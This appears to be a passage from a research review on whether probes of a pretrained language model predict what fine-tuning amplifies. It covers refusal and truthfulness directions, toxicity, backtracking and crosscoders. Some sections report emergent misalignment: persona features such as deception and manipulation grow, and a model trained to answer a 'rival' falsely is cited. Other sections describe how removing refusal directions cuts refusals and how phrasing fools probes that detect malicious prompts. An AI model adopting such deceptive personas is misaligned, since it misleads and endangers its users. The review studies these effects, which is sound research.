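In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the starting head causes the distortion, but during fine-tuning a language model usually keeps its pretrained output layer, which holds one vector for each token. Kumar and colleagues mention a similar option for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, where the text encoder can supply the head. This is good reason to expect less distortion in generative models than in classifiers with random heads.

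However, a sensible head can still be wrong for the new task. Suppose the fine-tuning data answer a harmful request with "Sorry", and the base model gives that token a probability of 2%, so the error is nearly as large as it could be. Gradient descent then pushes the final activation along 0.98 times the output vector for "Sorry", minus the output vectors of the other tokens, each weighted by its predicted probability. It pushes the activations for harmless requests, which the data might answer with "Sure", towards that token's vector instead. Fine-tuning therefore first separates the two kinds of request along a direction set by the output vectors of a few words. This direction may be only weakly related to the one in which the base model represents harm.

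That would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that tuning strengthened the push towards refusal without systematically making harmfulness easier to decode. It would also fit Du and colleagues' observation that removing the base model's refusal direction barely affected the chat model. But neither study tested this mechanism, and in the middle layers the push passes through all the later layers, which makes its direction harder to work out by hand.

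The theorem also assumes that the training data leave some input directions untouched, which is doubtful for language models. A thousand conversations of 500 tokens give half a million activations at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, far more than its 4,096 dimensions, so there is probably no direction perpendicular to all of them. The activations will still vary much less along some directions than others, and training will change the model's response to those directions more slowly, so a weaker form of distortion could persist.

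Kumar and colleagues note that the argument might still hold if every weight is treated as an input dimension, since a network has billions of weights. This works only while training stays in the lazy regime, where the network remains close to a linear approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work showing that fine-tuning through a model's own output words sometimes stays in this regime, but not always.

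Measurements from reinforcement learning suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's weights very little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in its runs neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA moved any weight by as much as 1% of the spread of the base model's weights. LoRA's total change was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's. Only full fine-tuning changed the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer. Small changes to billions of weights can still add up to a large change in an activation, so these measurements don't show how far any feature moved.

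### What this means for the direction prediction

In the linear model, a perfectly decodable feature grows along its old direction only if the head points along that direction and still leaves some error to correct. The feature must also respond only to input directions covered by the training data, or it will turn in input space as it grows. Probe accuracy doesn't show whether these conditions hold. A head initialized at zero can meet the first condition by learning the right direction before the features move much, and a partly trained probe can meet it by design. The best experimental support for the direction prediction in this line of work is Ren and colleagues' moderate case, where features stretched without turning much. That result depended on deliberately preparing the head.

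For a language model, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the activations at the probed layer would be more informative than probe accuracy, because it concerns the direction in which training will push those activations. A developer can compute it from the base model before any training. Early amplification is plausible if the gradients for harmful and harmless prompts differ along the probe's direction, but if they differ along some other direction, even a perfect probe is no reason to expect it. The gradient describes only the first steps of training, and changes in earlier layers can also alter the direction in which the activations move.

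## When a probe score misleads

A forecast based on probe scores can produce false positives (concepts that score well before fine-tuning but that fine-tuning doesn't amplify) and false negatives (concepts that score badly but that the tuned model quickly adopts). Research on probe validity has mostly looked at false positives, by checking whether a high score means that a model represents a concept and whether the model uses it. Few of these studies fine-tuned a model, so most of their evidence about the forecast is indirect.

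### When the probe memorises the answers

A probe learns from labels, so part of its score may come from the probe itself and not from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large that part can be. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. If the activations identify the word, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and score well even if ELMo doesn't represent parts of speech.

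Their control task, which Voita and Titov later reused, replaces each word's real part of speech with a fixed random tag. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe it was:

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

For a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units it was:

97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

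The larger probe was very slightly more accurate, but it could fit random tags almost as well as real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy at 97.2%. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a linear probe doesn't rule out memorising.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one a forecaster picks. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read off the first layer.

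Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible model for the control is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

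A control is most useful when it tests for the shortcut the researcher suspects, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state out of a model's written reasoning would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

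### Concepts that the model encodes but may not use

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model needs the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of them, so tense could not help with any answer. After training, a probe still distinguished past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When they trained the same network on an equally large ordinary sample, the probe scored 82.9%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

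Much of the information about tense came from pretraining. The networks started from pretrained word vectors, and when Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random ones, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This is fairly close to the situation in the forecast, where a pretrained model is trained further on a new task. Tense was still decodable after training, even though the task gave the model no reason to strengthen it. Finding a concept in the tuned model is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning amplified it. The networks used an architecture older than the transformer, and the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the exact numbers may not carry over to linear probes on current models.

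Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by deleting it from the activations and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the activations so that this probe no longer worked, then trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did more than one point better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

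| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
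| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes accurately identified the start and end of phrases, but deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance (Spearman's ρ = 0.085), although six is a very small sample.

The large effects are harder to interpret than the null ones. Deleting the grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. But when Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to 73.8%, so most of the loss does seem to come from the property or something closely related to it.

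BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and then simply carry the information along. The result also depends on which tokens one tests. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it did in pretraining, deleting phrase-boundary information reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while deleting random directions reduced it by 0.3 to 0.4.

These experiments test whether a model uses a concept now, but fine-tuning might teach it to use a concept that it currently ignores. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies cases in which a language model mixes up which item in its prompt belongs to which entity, although a probe can decode the right pairing. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models. The later layers could use the information once it was stronger, and fine-tuning could plausibly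 strengthen it in the same way. A concept that the base model doesn't use is therefore a false positive only if the model still doesn't use it after fine-tuning.

### When the probe reads a correlated concept

A probe can also score well because it reads something that tends to occur with the concept. One might expect this only when the concept itself is hard to read. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it can happen even when the concept alone would give 100% accuracy. (This is a different group from the one behind the feature-distortion theorem.)

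In this invented example, the activations have two features, harmful intent and alarming wording:

| Request | Intent | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Blatantly harmful | 3 | −1 |
| Nearly harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Clearly harmless | −3 | 1 |

Intent alone perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests. If the four groups are equally large, wording matches the label exactly half the time, so wording alone can't predict the label.

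A max-margin probe chooses the direction that keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. If the probe uses intent alone, the nearest examples are at a distance of 1, but if its direction turns 45 degrees towards wording, every example is at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The max-margin probe therefore gives both features equal weight. Logistic regression on separable data converges to the same direction if it trains for long enough. More generally, the probe gives weight to a correlated feature whenever that feature separates the classes among the examples nearest the boundary.

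Suppose fine-tuning then triples the wording feature and leaves intent unchanged. The variance along the old probe direction doubles, from 2 to 4. A researcher who had predicted growth in the model's representation of harmful intent would conclude that the prediction was right, even though only wording grew. Increased variance along a probe direction is evidence of amplification, but it isn't enough to identify which concept fine-tuning amplified.

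The same flaw affects deletion experiments, which use probes to decide what to delete. Kumar, Tan and Sharma built classifiers that ignored a concept by construction, then deleted the concept with Elazar and colleagues' method. The deletion should have had no effect, but on the sentence-pair task, with negation words as the concept, it reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the concept correlated at all with the label. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

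Deleting part-of-speech information may have removed other useful information too, which weakens the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. It doesn't weaken the finding on phrase boundaries, since deleting too much would only have made damage more likely.

*False Sense of Security*, by Wang and colleagues, shows this problem in probes that detect malicious prompts. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 99.5% of prompts in the original test correctly. The researchers then used GPT-4o to turn malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, such as "How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb", and the probes correctly classified only 20.6% of these as harmless. This rose to 96% when GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests to remove the telltale phrasing. A simple word-counting classifier also scored above 95% on most of the original datasets.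 If someone had used these probes to predict that fine-tuning would amplify "harmfulness", the prediction would have been largely about how requests are phrased.

### A bias that becomes easier to extract and matters less

Lovering and colleagues found that a tuned model tends to follow the features that the pretrained model could easily learn to detect. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found evidence that a feature can be easy to extract from a tuned model even if the model doesn't rely on it.

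Mendelson and Belinkov studied the failure that prompted Lovering and colleagues' experiments, BERT's reliance on word overlap between two sentences. Debiasing methods try to remove this reliance, usually by training a weak model that learns the shortcut, then giving less weight to examples that can be classified correctly with it. Mendelson and Belinkov fitted linear probes for word overlap to frozen representations and computed MDL. They report it as compression, the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one, so higher compression means that the bias is easier to extract. They measured reliance on the bias with pairs in which the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

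| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | not tested |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 77.4% | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Debiased, eight versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 90.9% to 93.6% | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Every debiased model relied less on word overlap than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, yet the overlap was easier to extract from all of them. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods made the overlap even easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, models that improved more also tended to have a more extractable bias, though each correlation covered only six to eight models. Two methods were exceptions on a second dataset, where they improved behaviour without making the bias easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning had.

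One plausible explanation is that a model has to detect word overlap to discount it. If so, a feature's extractability before fine-tuning can still help predict whether a model adopts it under an ordinary loss, as Lovering and colleagues found, but its extractability afterwards doesn't measure how much the model relies on it. A debiased model could represent overlap more strongly, which would fit the direction prediction, and still rely on it less, which would contradict the reliance prediction. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't compare directions, so the representation of overlap may have strengthened along its old direction or along a new one.

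They also compared the pretrained model with the tuned one, which few probing studies do. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the compression of word overlap from 1.9 to 3.2, but lowered it for nearly all of nine general sentence properties, including tense, which fell from 3.05 to 2.38. The probes for overlap and tense used different datasets, so their scores aren't exactly comparable. Still, tense was at least as extractable as overlap before fine-tuning, and its compression fell while that of overlap rose. A concept's usefulness for the new task, which a probe can't measure, probably explains this difference better than extractability does.

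### Concepts that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can give a false negative when a concept isn't encoded along a single direction. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they agree. No line separates the cases where they agree from those where they don't, and a logistic regression gives both features a weight of zero and does no better than chance. A network with one hidden layer can compute the concept exactly. A language model has many such layers after the probed one, so fine-tuning could teach it to compute the concept from two features that are each easy to decode.

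In an artificial task from Ravichander and colleagues' work, a network reads two strings and decides whether they begin with the same letter, which neither string reveals alone. A small network can learn this, but the experiment didn't start from a base model that could be probed, so it doesn't measure how quickly fine-tuning would adopt a feature that combines information from two inputs.

Some evidence suggests that language models encode certain facts non-linearly. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a probe with a hidden layer scored above 0.7 on all five families of factual concepts at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, while a linear readout scored zero. That readout appears to pass the activations through the model's own output layer, so a linear probe with its own trained weights might have scored higher.

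How well a linear probe can read a concept may also depend on the layer. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed language models for learners' writing proficiency. In Qwen3-4B, linear probes got worse after about layer 25, and the paper suggests that the model changes from a linear to a non-linear representation there. After that layer, the linear probes also failed to generalise to writing from other collections. Someone who probed only the last few layers would probably have concluded that the model barely represents proficiency.

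The same applies to token positions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker probed three models for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that reading the last token always separated the classes better than taking the largest value across all tokens. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) averaged the activations over a passage's tokens, and on two reading tasks these averages did little better than random vectors. They suspect that averaging was the problem. If so, someone forecasting from those scores would have ruled out a concept that the model may well represent.

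A linear probe can also score badly because it overfits. Immer and colleagues found that linear probes on BERT did much worse on new data than on their training data unless training included a strong enough penalty on large weights.

### Repairs

Each of the standard repairs catches some of these errors and leaves others.

| Repair | What it can catch | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorises words or reads position | Whether the model uses the concept |
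| Test set from another source | The probe relies on phrasing peculiar to its training set | Shortcuts that both sets share |
| MDL or Bayesian score | Overfitting, accuracies that are all near the ceiling, and, with a flexible probe, non-linear encoding | What the later layers do with the concept |
| Causal intervention | The concept is decodable but has no effect on the output | Whether fine-tuning will give it an effect |
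| Feature scale | A concept with a perfect score but a tiny presence | Which concept the direction carries |

In recent large models, probes have given mixed results on data from a different source than their training data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes for whether a model can answer a question worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently across domains, such as from facts to mathematics. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that probes trained on one programming benchmark stayed well above chance on another, though the best results still required training on the target benchmark. According to *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), probes trained on benchmark questions keep a useful signal about factual accuracy when models write freely. *Building Production-Ready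 Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and long multi-turn conversations.

Probes for a model's own uncertainty seem to transfer to a new dataset better than Wang and colleagues' probes for malicious prompts did. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues took malicious and harmless prompts from separate collections, so a probe could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. For forecasting what fine-tuning will amplify, the most relevant second test set is the fine-tuning data itself, because the concept has to be readable there for training to strengthen it.

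Bayesian scores handle overfitting by asking how probable the observed labels are, averaged over every setting of the probe's weights and not only the best one. This average is known as the evidence:

p(labels | activations, probe type) = ∫ p(labels | activations, θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the probe's weights and p(θ) for how plausible each setting is before we see any labels. Suppose that, for ten yes-or-no labels, a simple probe can produce only 4 different labellings and a flexible one can produce all 1,024, and that each probe is equally likely in advance to produce any of its labellings. If the true labelling is one of the 4, both probes can fit it perfectly, but the evidence is 1/4 for the simple probe and 1/1,024 for the flexible one. Encoding the labels therefore takes 2 bits with the simple probe and 10 with the flexible one, which is why Immer and colleagues regard the evidence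 and MDL as equivalent for probabilistic probes.

Immer and colleagues computed the model evidence for linear probes and for probes with one or two hidden layers, and kept the best probe for each representation. By this measure, random vectors did not beat pretrained representations on any of 28 tasks, though they sometimes do when probes are compared by accuracy. For tasks about single words and grammatical relations, the best probe usually had a hidden layer, so linear probes alone would have underrated some of these properties. But model evidence is still computed on a frozen model, so it misses effects of full fine-tuning that Lovering and colleagues' unfrozen classifiers could pick up.

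Causal interventions come closest to testing whether a model uses a concept, but the direction that reads a concept best is usually not the one that changes the model most. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions, from the simple difference between the two class averages to a version that also accounts for the spread within each class. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the simple difference or closer to it than the best direction for probing was.

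A probe's weights depend on the variance within each class as well as the difference between the class averages. Suppose the averages differ by 1 along each of two dimensions, and the variance within each class is 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The best probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives the direction (1, 1/9). This is 39 degrees away from (1, 1), the direction in which the class averages differ. A researcher who tracks only the probe's weights could therefore mistake a change in the spread of the data for a rotation of the concept. Tracking the difference in averages too would help avoid this mistake.

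*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions that most influence later layers. This substantially improved steering, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Such a probe might be a better basis for a forecast because it excludes directions that have little effect on the rest of the network. However, the paper studies steering in existing models and doesn't test what fine-tuning amplifies.

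Pushing a model along a learned direction changes its behavior in some experiments but not in others. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), pushing along a direction learned from 200 questions shifted the model's results on 617 new questions by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes, while random directions had no significant effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could decode the truth perfectly from a reward-trained model that always answered falsely to a "rival", but small pushes along the probe's direction produced no true answers in 1,000 trials. Larger pushes might still have an effect, and the null result is weak evidence about what further training would do.

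In the two-feature calculation, accuracy couldn't show which feature would dominate. Reporting scale beside accuracy addresses this problem, but raw scale isn't comparable between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. To make the figures comparable, a forecaster can divide the variance along a concept's direction by the average variance per dimension at the same layer, and report the result for every concept that could compete for the same task.

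## Comparing language models before and after fine-tuning

The most direct test of the direction prediction is to look for the same direction in a language model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have done this for truthfulness, refusal, toxicity, a reasoning habit and broad misbehaviour. The results vary by concept. They also depend partly on the method, because some methods can only detect growth in existing directions, while others tend to misclassify existing directions as new.

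### Truthfulness and refusal

Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction differs between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. They made the same comparison for truthfulness and also included a second model that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same base only on example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Each prompt contained two true and two false example statements, then a new statement, such as one about which country a city is in. The truthfulness direction is the average activation at the last token for true statements minus the average for false ones. The three models' directions had high cosine similarity. Du and colleagues then built the direction from five collections of statements and used it as a probe on a sixth.

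| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Classes of animal | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| Assorted facts | 77.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

On the chat model, the base model's probe outperformed the chat model's own on three of the six collections. The base model's direction also still controls the chat model's output. Du and colleagues added or subtracted each model's direction to flip the chat model's answer, and measured the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) as a share of the largest possible change. Depending on the collection, this share was 62% to 88% with the chat model's own direction and 66% to 90% with the base model's.

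Fine-tuning therefore preserved this direction but did not clearly amplify it. The base model's probe was more accurate on cities when applied to the chat model (96%, up from 81%), which could mean that the activations for true and false statements had moved apart. On the other collections, its accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. The probe also has no offset, so its accuracy can change if all the activations shift together. Measuring the variance along the direction would be a better test of amplification.

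Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning kept the base model's representations of facts and developed new ones as well. They ran a false statement through a model, replaced one activation with the one from a matching true statement, and checked whether the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". The positions where this worked were almost the same in the base and chat models, with correlations of at least 0.98 across seven collections of statements. When they moved activations between the two models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but those from the chat model often failed in the base model. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because the base model might also fail to use an old representation whose scale or angle had changed.

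The base model's refusal direction had little effect in the base model itself, which refused 21% of harmful prompts normally and 17% with the direction removed. Adding that direction to harmless prompts made the SFT model refuse 85% of them, but the chat model refused only 8%. The SFT model's direction had a much larger effect in the chat model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the chat model refuse 98% of harmless ones. Two models tuned separately from the same base had therefore learned related refusal directions, neither of which was close to the base model's. The two directions may be related because both models learned to begin refusals with similar words.

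Measured by angle, the tuned model's refusal direction is new. But Du and colleagues also report that this direction affects the base model when transferred back to it. The base model's later layers could apparently turn the direction into a refusal before anyone trained them to, even though harmful prompts did not move the model's activations that way. A probe on the base model's activations can't detect this ability.

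### Toxicity after preference training

Fine-tuning may leave a concept's directions unchanged even if the concept is easy to decode and relevant to the fine-tuning task. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this for toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a linear probe on last-layer activations from a large set of online comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

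Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that write along the probe's direction. Each unit in an MLP block has a key vector, which determines how strongly the unit fires on a given activation, and a value vector, which the unit adds to the activation in proportion to how strongly it fires. They collected 128 value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found that the top ones promoted insults and obscenities. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer cut this to 0.245, so the direction affected the model's output as well as being decodable.

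The fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred continuations were GPT-2's own, and the rejected ones came from GPT-2 steered towards toxic text with the same probe. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208.

The toxic value vectors had hardly changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic units fired less, because earlier layers now added a small shift that moved the activations away from the region where those units' keys respond. The shift came from many units that were mostly inactive on these prompts. An inactive unit in GPT-2 outputs a slightly negative number instead of zero. Training had moved these units' value vectors in the direction opposite to the shift, and multiplying by the negative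 outputs reversed that change.

To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten so that the units activated more easily. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, almost exactly its original value.

The model kept the units that produce toxic text and learned to avoid activating them, which is neither amplification nor a new use for the old direction. Lee and colleagues suggest the changes may have been so small and widely spread because DPO penalises drifting from the original model, so ordinary fine-tuning might behave differently. The measurements also cover only the units that produce toxic text, so the model's ability to recognise it could have become stronger at the same time, as the representation of word overlap did in Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models.

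### A backtracking direction that only the tuned model uses

The clearest example of repurposing comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They often backtrack, abandoning one line of reasoning for another, typically with a word such as "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, by Ward, Lin and colleagues, traces part of this behavior to a direction in the base model. The paper compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it.

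They found the direction in four steps:

1. The reasoning model wrote out its reasoning on 300 prompts from ten categories.
2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the reasoning model backtracked.
3. The base model and the reasoning model each read the same texts, while the researchers recorded activations at layer 10.
4. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the texts as a whole.

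The tokens taken from before the backtracking usually included the start of the previous sentence, so the direction could reflect whatever leads a model to reconsider rather than the word "Wait". A direction computed from these earlier tokens also had a stronger effect than one computed from the tokens where backtracking began.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength tried. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that fine-tuning changed the later layers so that it triggers backtracking.

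Several controls support this. The base direction doesn't raise the probability of "wait" or "but" directly through the output layer. Adding the average activation, random noise, or directions for other reasoning steps had clearly less effect, though noise alone made the model say "Wait" somewhat more often. The researchers measured backtracking by counting keywords, which agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's labels, with an F1 score of 64% without steering and 54% at the strongest steering. By their own reading, about 83% of the flagged sentences were real backtracking.

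The experiment doesn't rule out amplification, because the direction could also have grown in scale, but it does create a problem for forecasts based on probes. When Ward and colleagues used the base direction as a probe, it was active across many kinds of text and did not clearly track backtracking, which sometimes occurred without it and sometimes didn't occur when it was active. They suspect that it is one of several cues the model combines. Someone who scored this direction as a probe for backtracking would probably have dismissed it, even though the fine-tuned model uses it.

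Labels are also difficult to get, because the base model doesn't backtrack. Ward and colleagues needed the tuned model's text to find the direction. A forecaster could perhaps use text from another reasoning model, but would first have to suspect that fine-tuning would produce backtracking. The researchers studied one pair of models and describe their result mainly as an existence proof.

### Emergent misalignment and features that grew

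The strongest evidence for amplification comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour. A model fine-tuned to give wrong advice about car maintenance may, for example, suggest robbing a bank to someone who asks how to make money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o to see what such training had changed. (This is a different group from the one behind *False Sense of Security*.)

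Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, which yielded 2.1 million features, or latents, each with its own direction. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after narrow fine-tuning and measured how much each latent's average activation had risen. For 1,000 latents with large increases, they added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Ten latents had the strongest effects.

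The most powerful of the ten latents was a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The latent was active in every misaligned model examined. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, although a reward carries much less information than a set of written examples. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the training drew on something the model already represented.

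This is amplification of an existing direction, with causal tests in both models. However, the method could hardly have found anything else, because it used the same dictionary, built from pretraining text, before and after fine-tuning. That dictionary can detect an existing direction becoming more active, but a new direction created by fine-tuning would mostly fall in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The "before" model was also an ordinary chat version of GPT-4o, so the comparison starts after most of the changes that turn a base model into an assistant.

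*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, which are characters that users ask a model to play to get around its rules. It also suppressed existing features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment in up to 62% of an aligned model's answers. A search of a million pretraining documents for the ones that most activated these features turned up stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. Training on text that matches an existing feature is apparently not enough to amplify it in a way that changes behaviour.

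Amplification may also be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can both push the assistant towards a darker character and damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, tracking a few persona directions would miss some of the change.

### Crosscoders and features that looked new

To detect new directions, a method needs a dictionary that covers both models. A crosscoder learns one. For each input it computes a set of latent activations fⱼ, most of them zero, and uses the same activations to reconstruct both models. Each latent has two vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model:

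base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ(chat) + constant

If a latent's chat vector is long and its base vector has shrunk to nothing, only the chat model appears to use the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the standard measure for this:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

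Latents with Δ from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only.

On this scale, a feature that fine-tuning greatly amplifies counts as new. If fine-tuning makes a feature g times larger, Δ = 1 − 1/(2g). A feature that grows by 25% has a Δ of 0.6. One that grows fivefold has a Δ of 0.9, which puts it in the chat-only group even though the base model represents it along the same direction.

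The training procedure adds two further errors. One, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, comes from the L1 penalty that the original crosscoder uses to encourage sparsity. The penalty is proportional to fⱼ·(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖). Suppose a feature contributes 0.3 to the base activation and 1 to the chat activation, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit. In the simplest case, each reconstructed contribution m minimises (true contribution − m)² + 0.8m, which makes it 0.4 less than the true contribution, or zero if the true contribution is below 0.4. The chat contribution becomes 0.6 and the base contribution becomes 0. The feature then appears to be new in the chat model, although it was already in the base model and grew about threefold.

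Minder and colleagues call the other error latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept with vectors of length 1, the penalty on one shared latent is fⱼ·(1 + 1). The total penalty on two separate latents, one for each model, is fⱼ·1 + fⱼ·1, which is the same. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, the crosscoder may list one concept twice, once as lost in fine-tuning and once as gained. They found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

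Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, which produced 3,176 chat-only latents. To check whether these latents were specific to the chat model, they calculated the multiple of each latent's chat vector that best explained the base model's activations, and divided it by the same number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They applied the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and to the part it had missed. Most of the latents failed the test for being chat-specific. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning or medical knowledge.

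They then trained a second crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch and doesn't directly penalize the length of the vectors. Under this rule, using two latents for the same concept takes up a place that another latent could use. The second crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. They included latents for users stating false information, for questions about the model's own feelings, and for several distinct reasons to refuse. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

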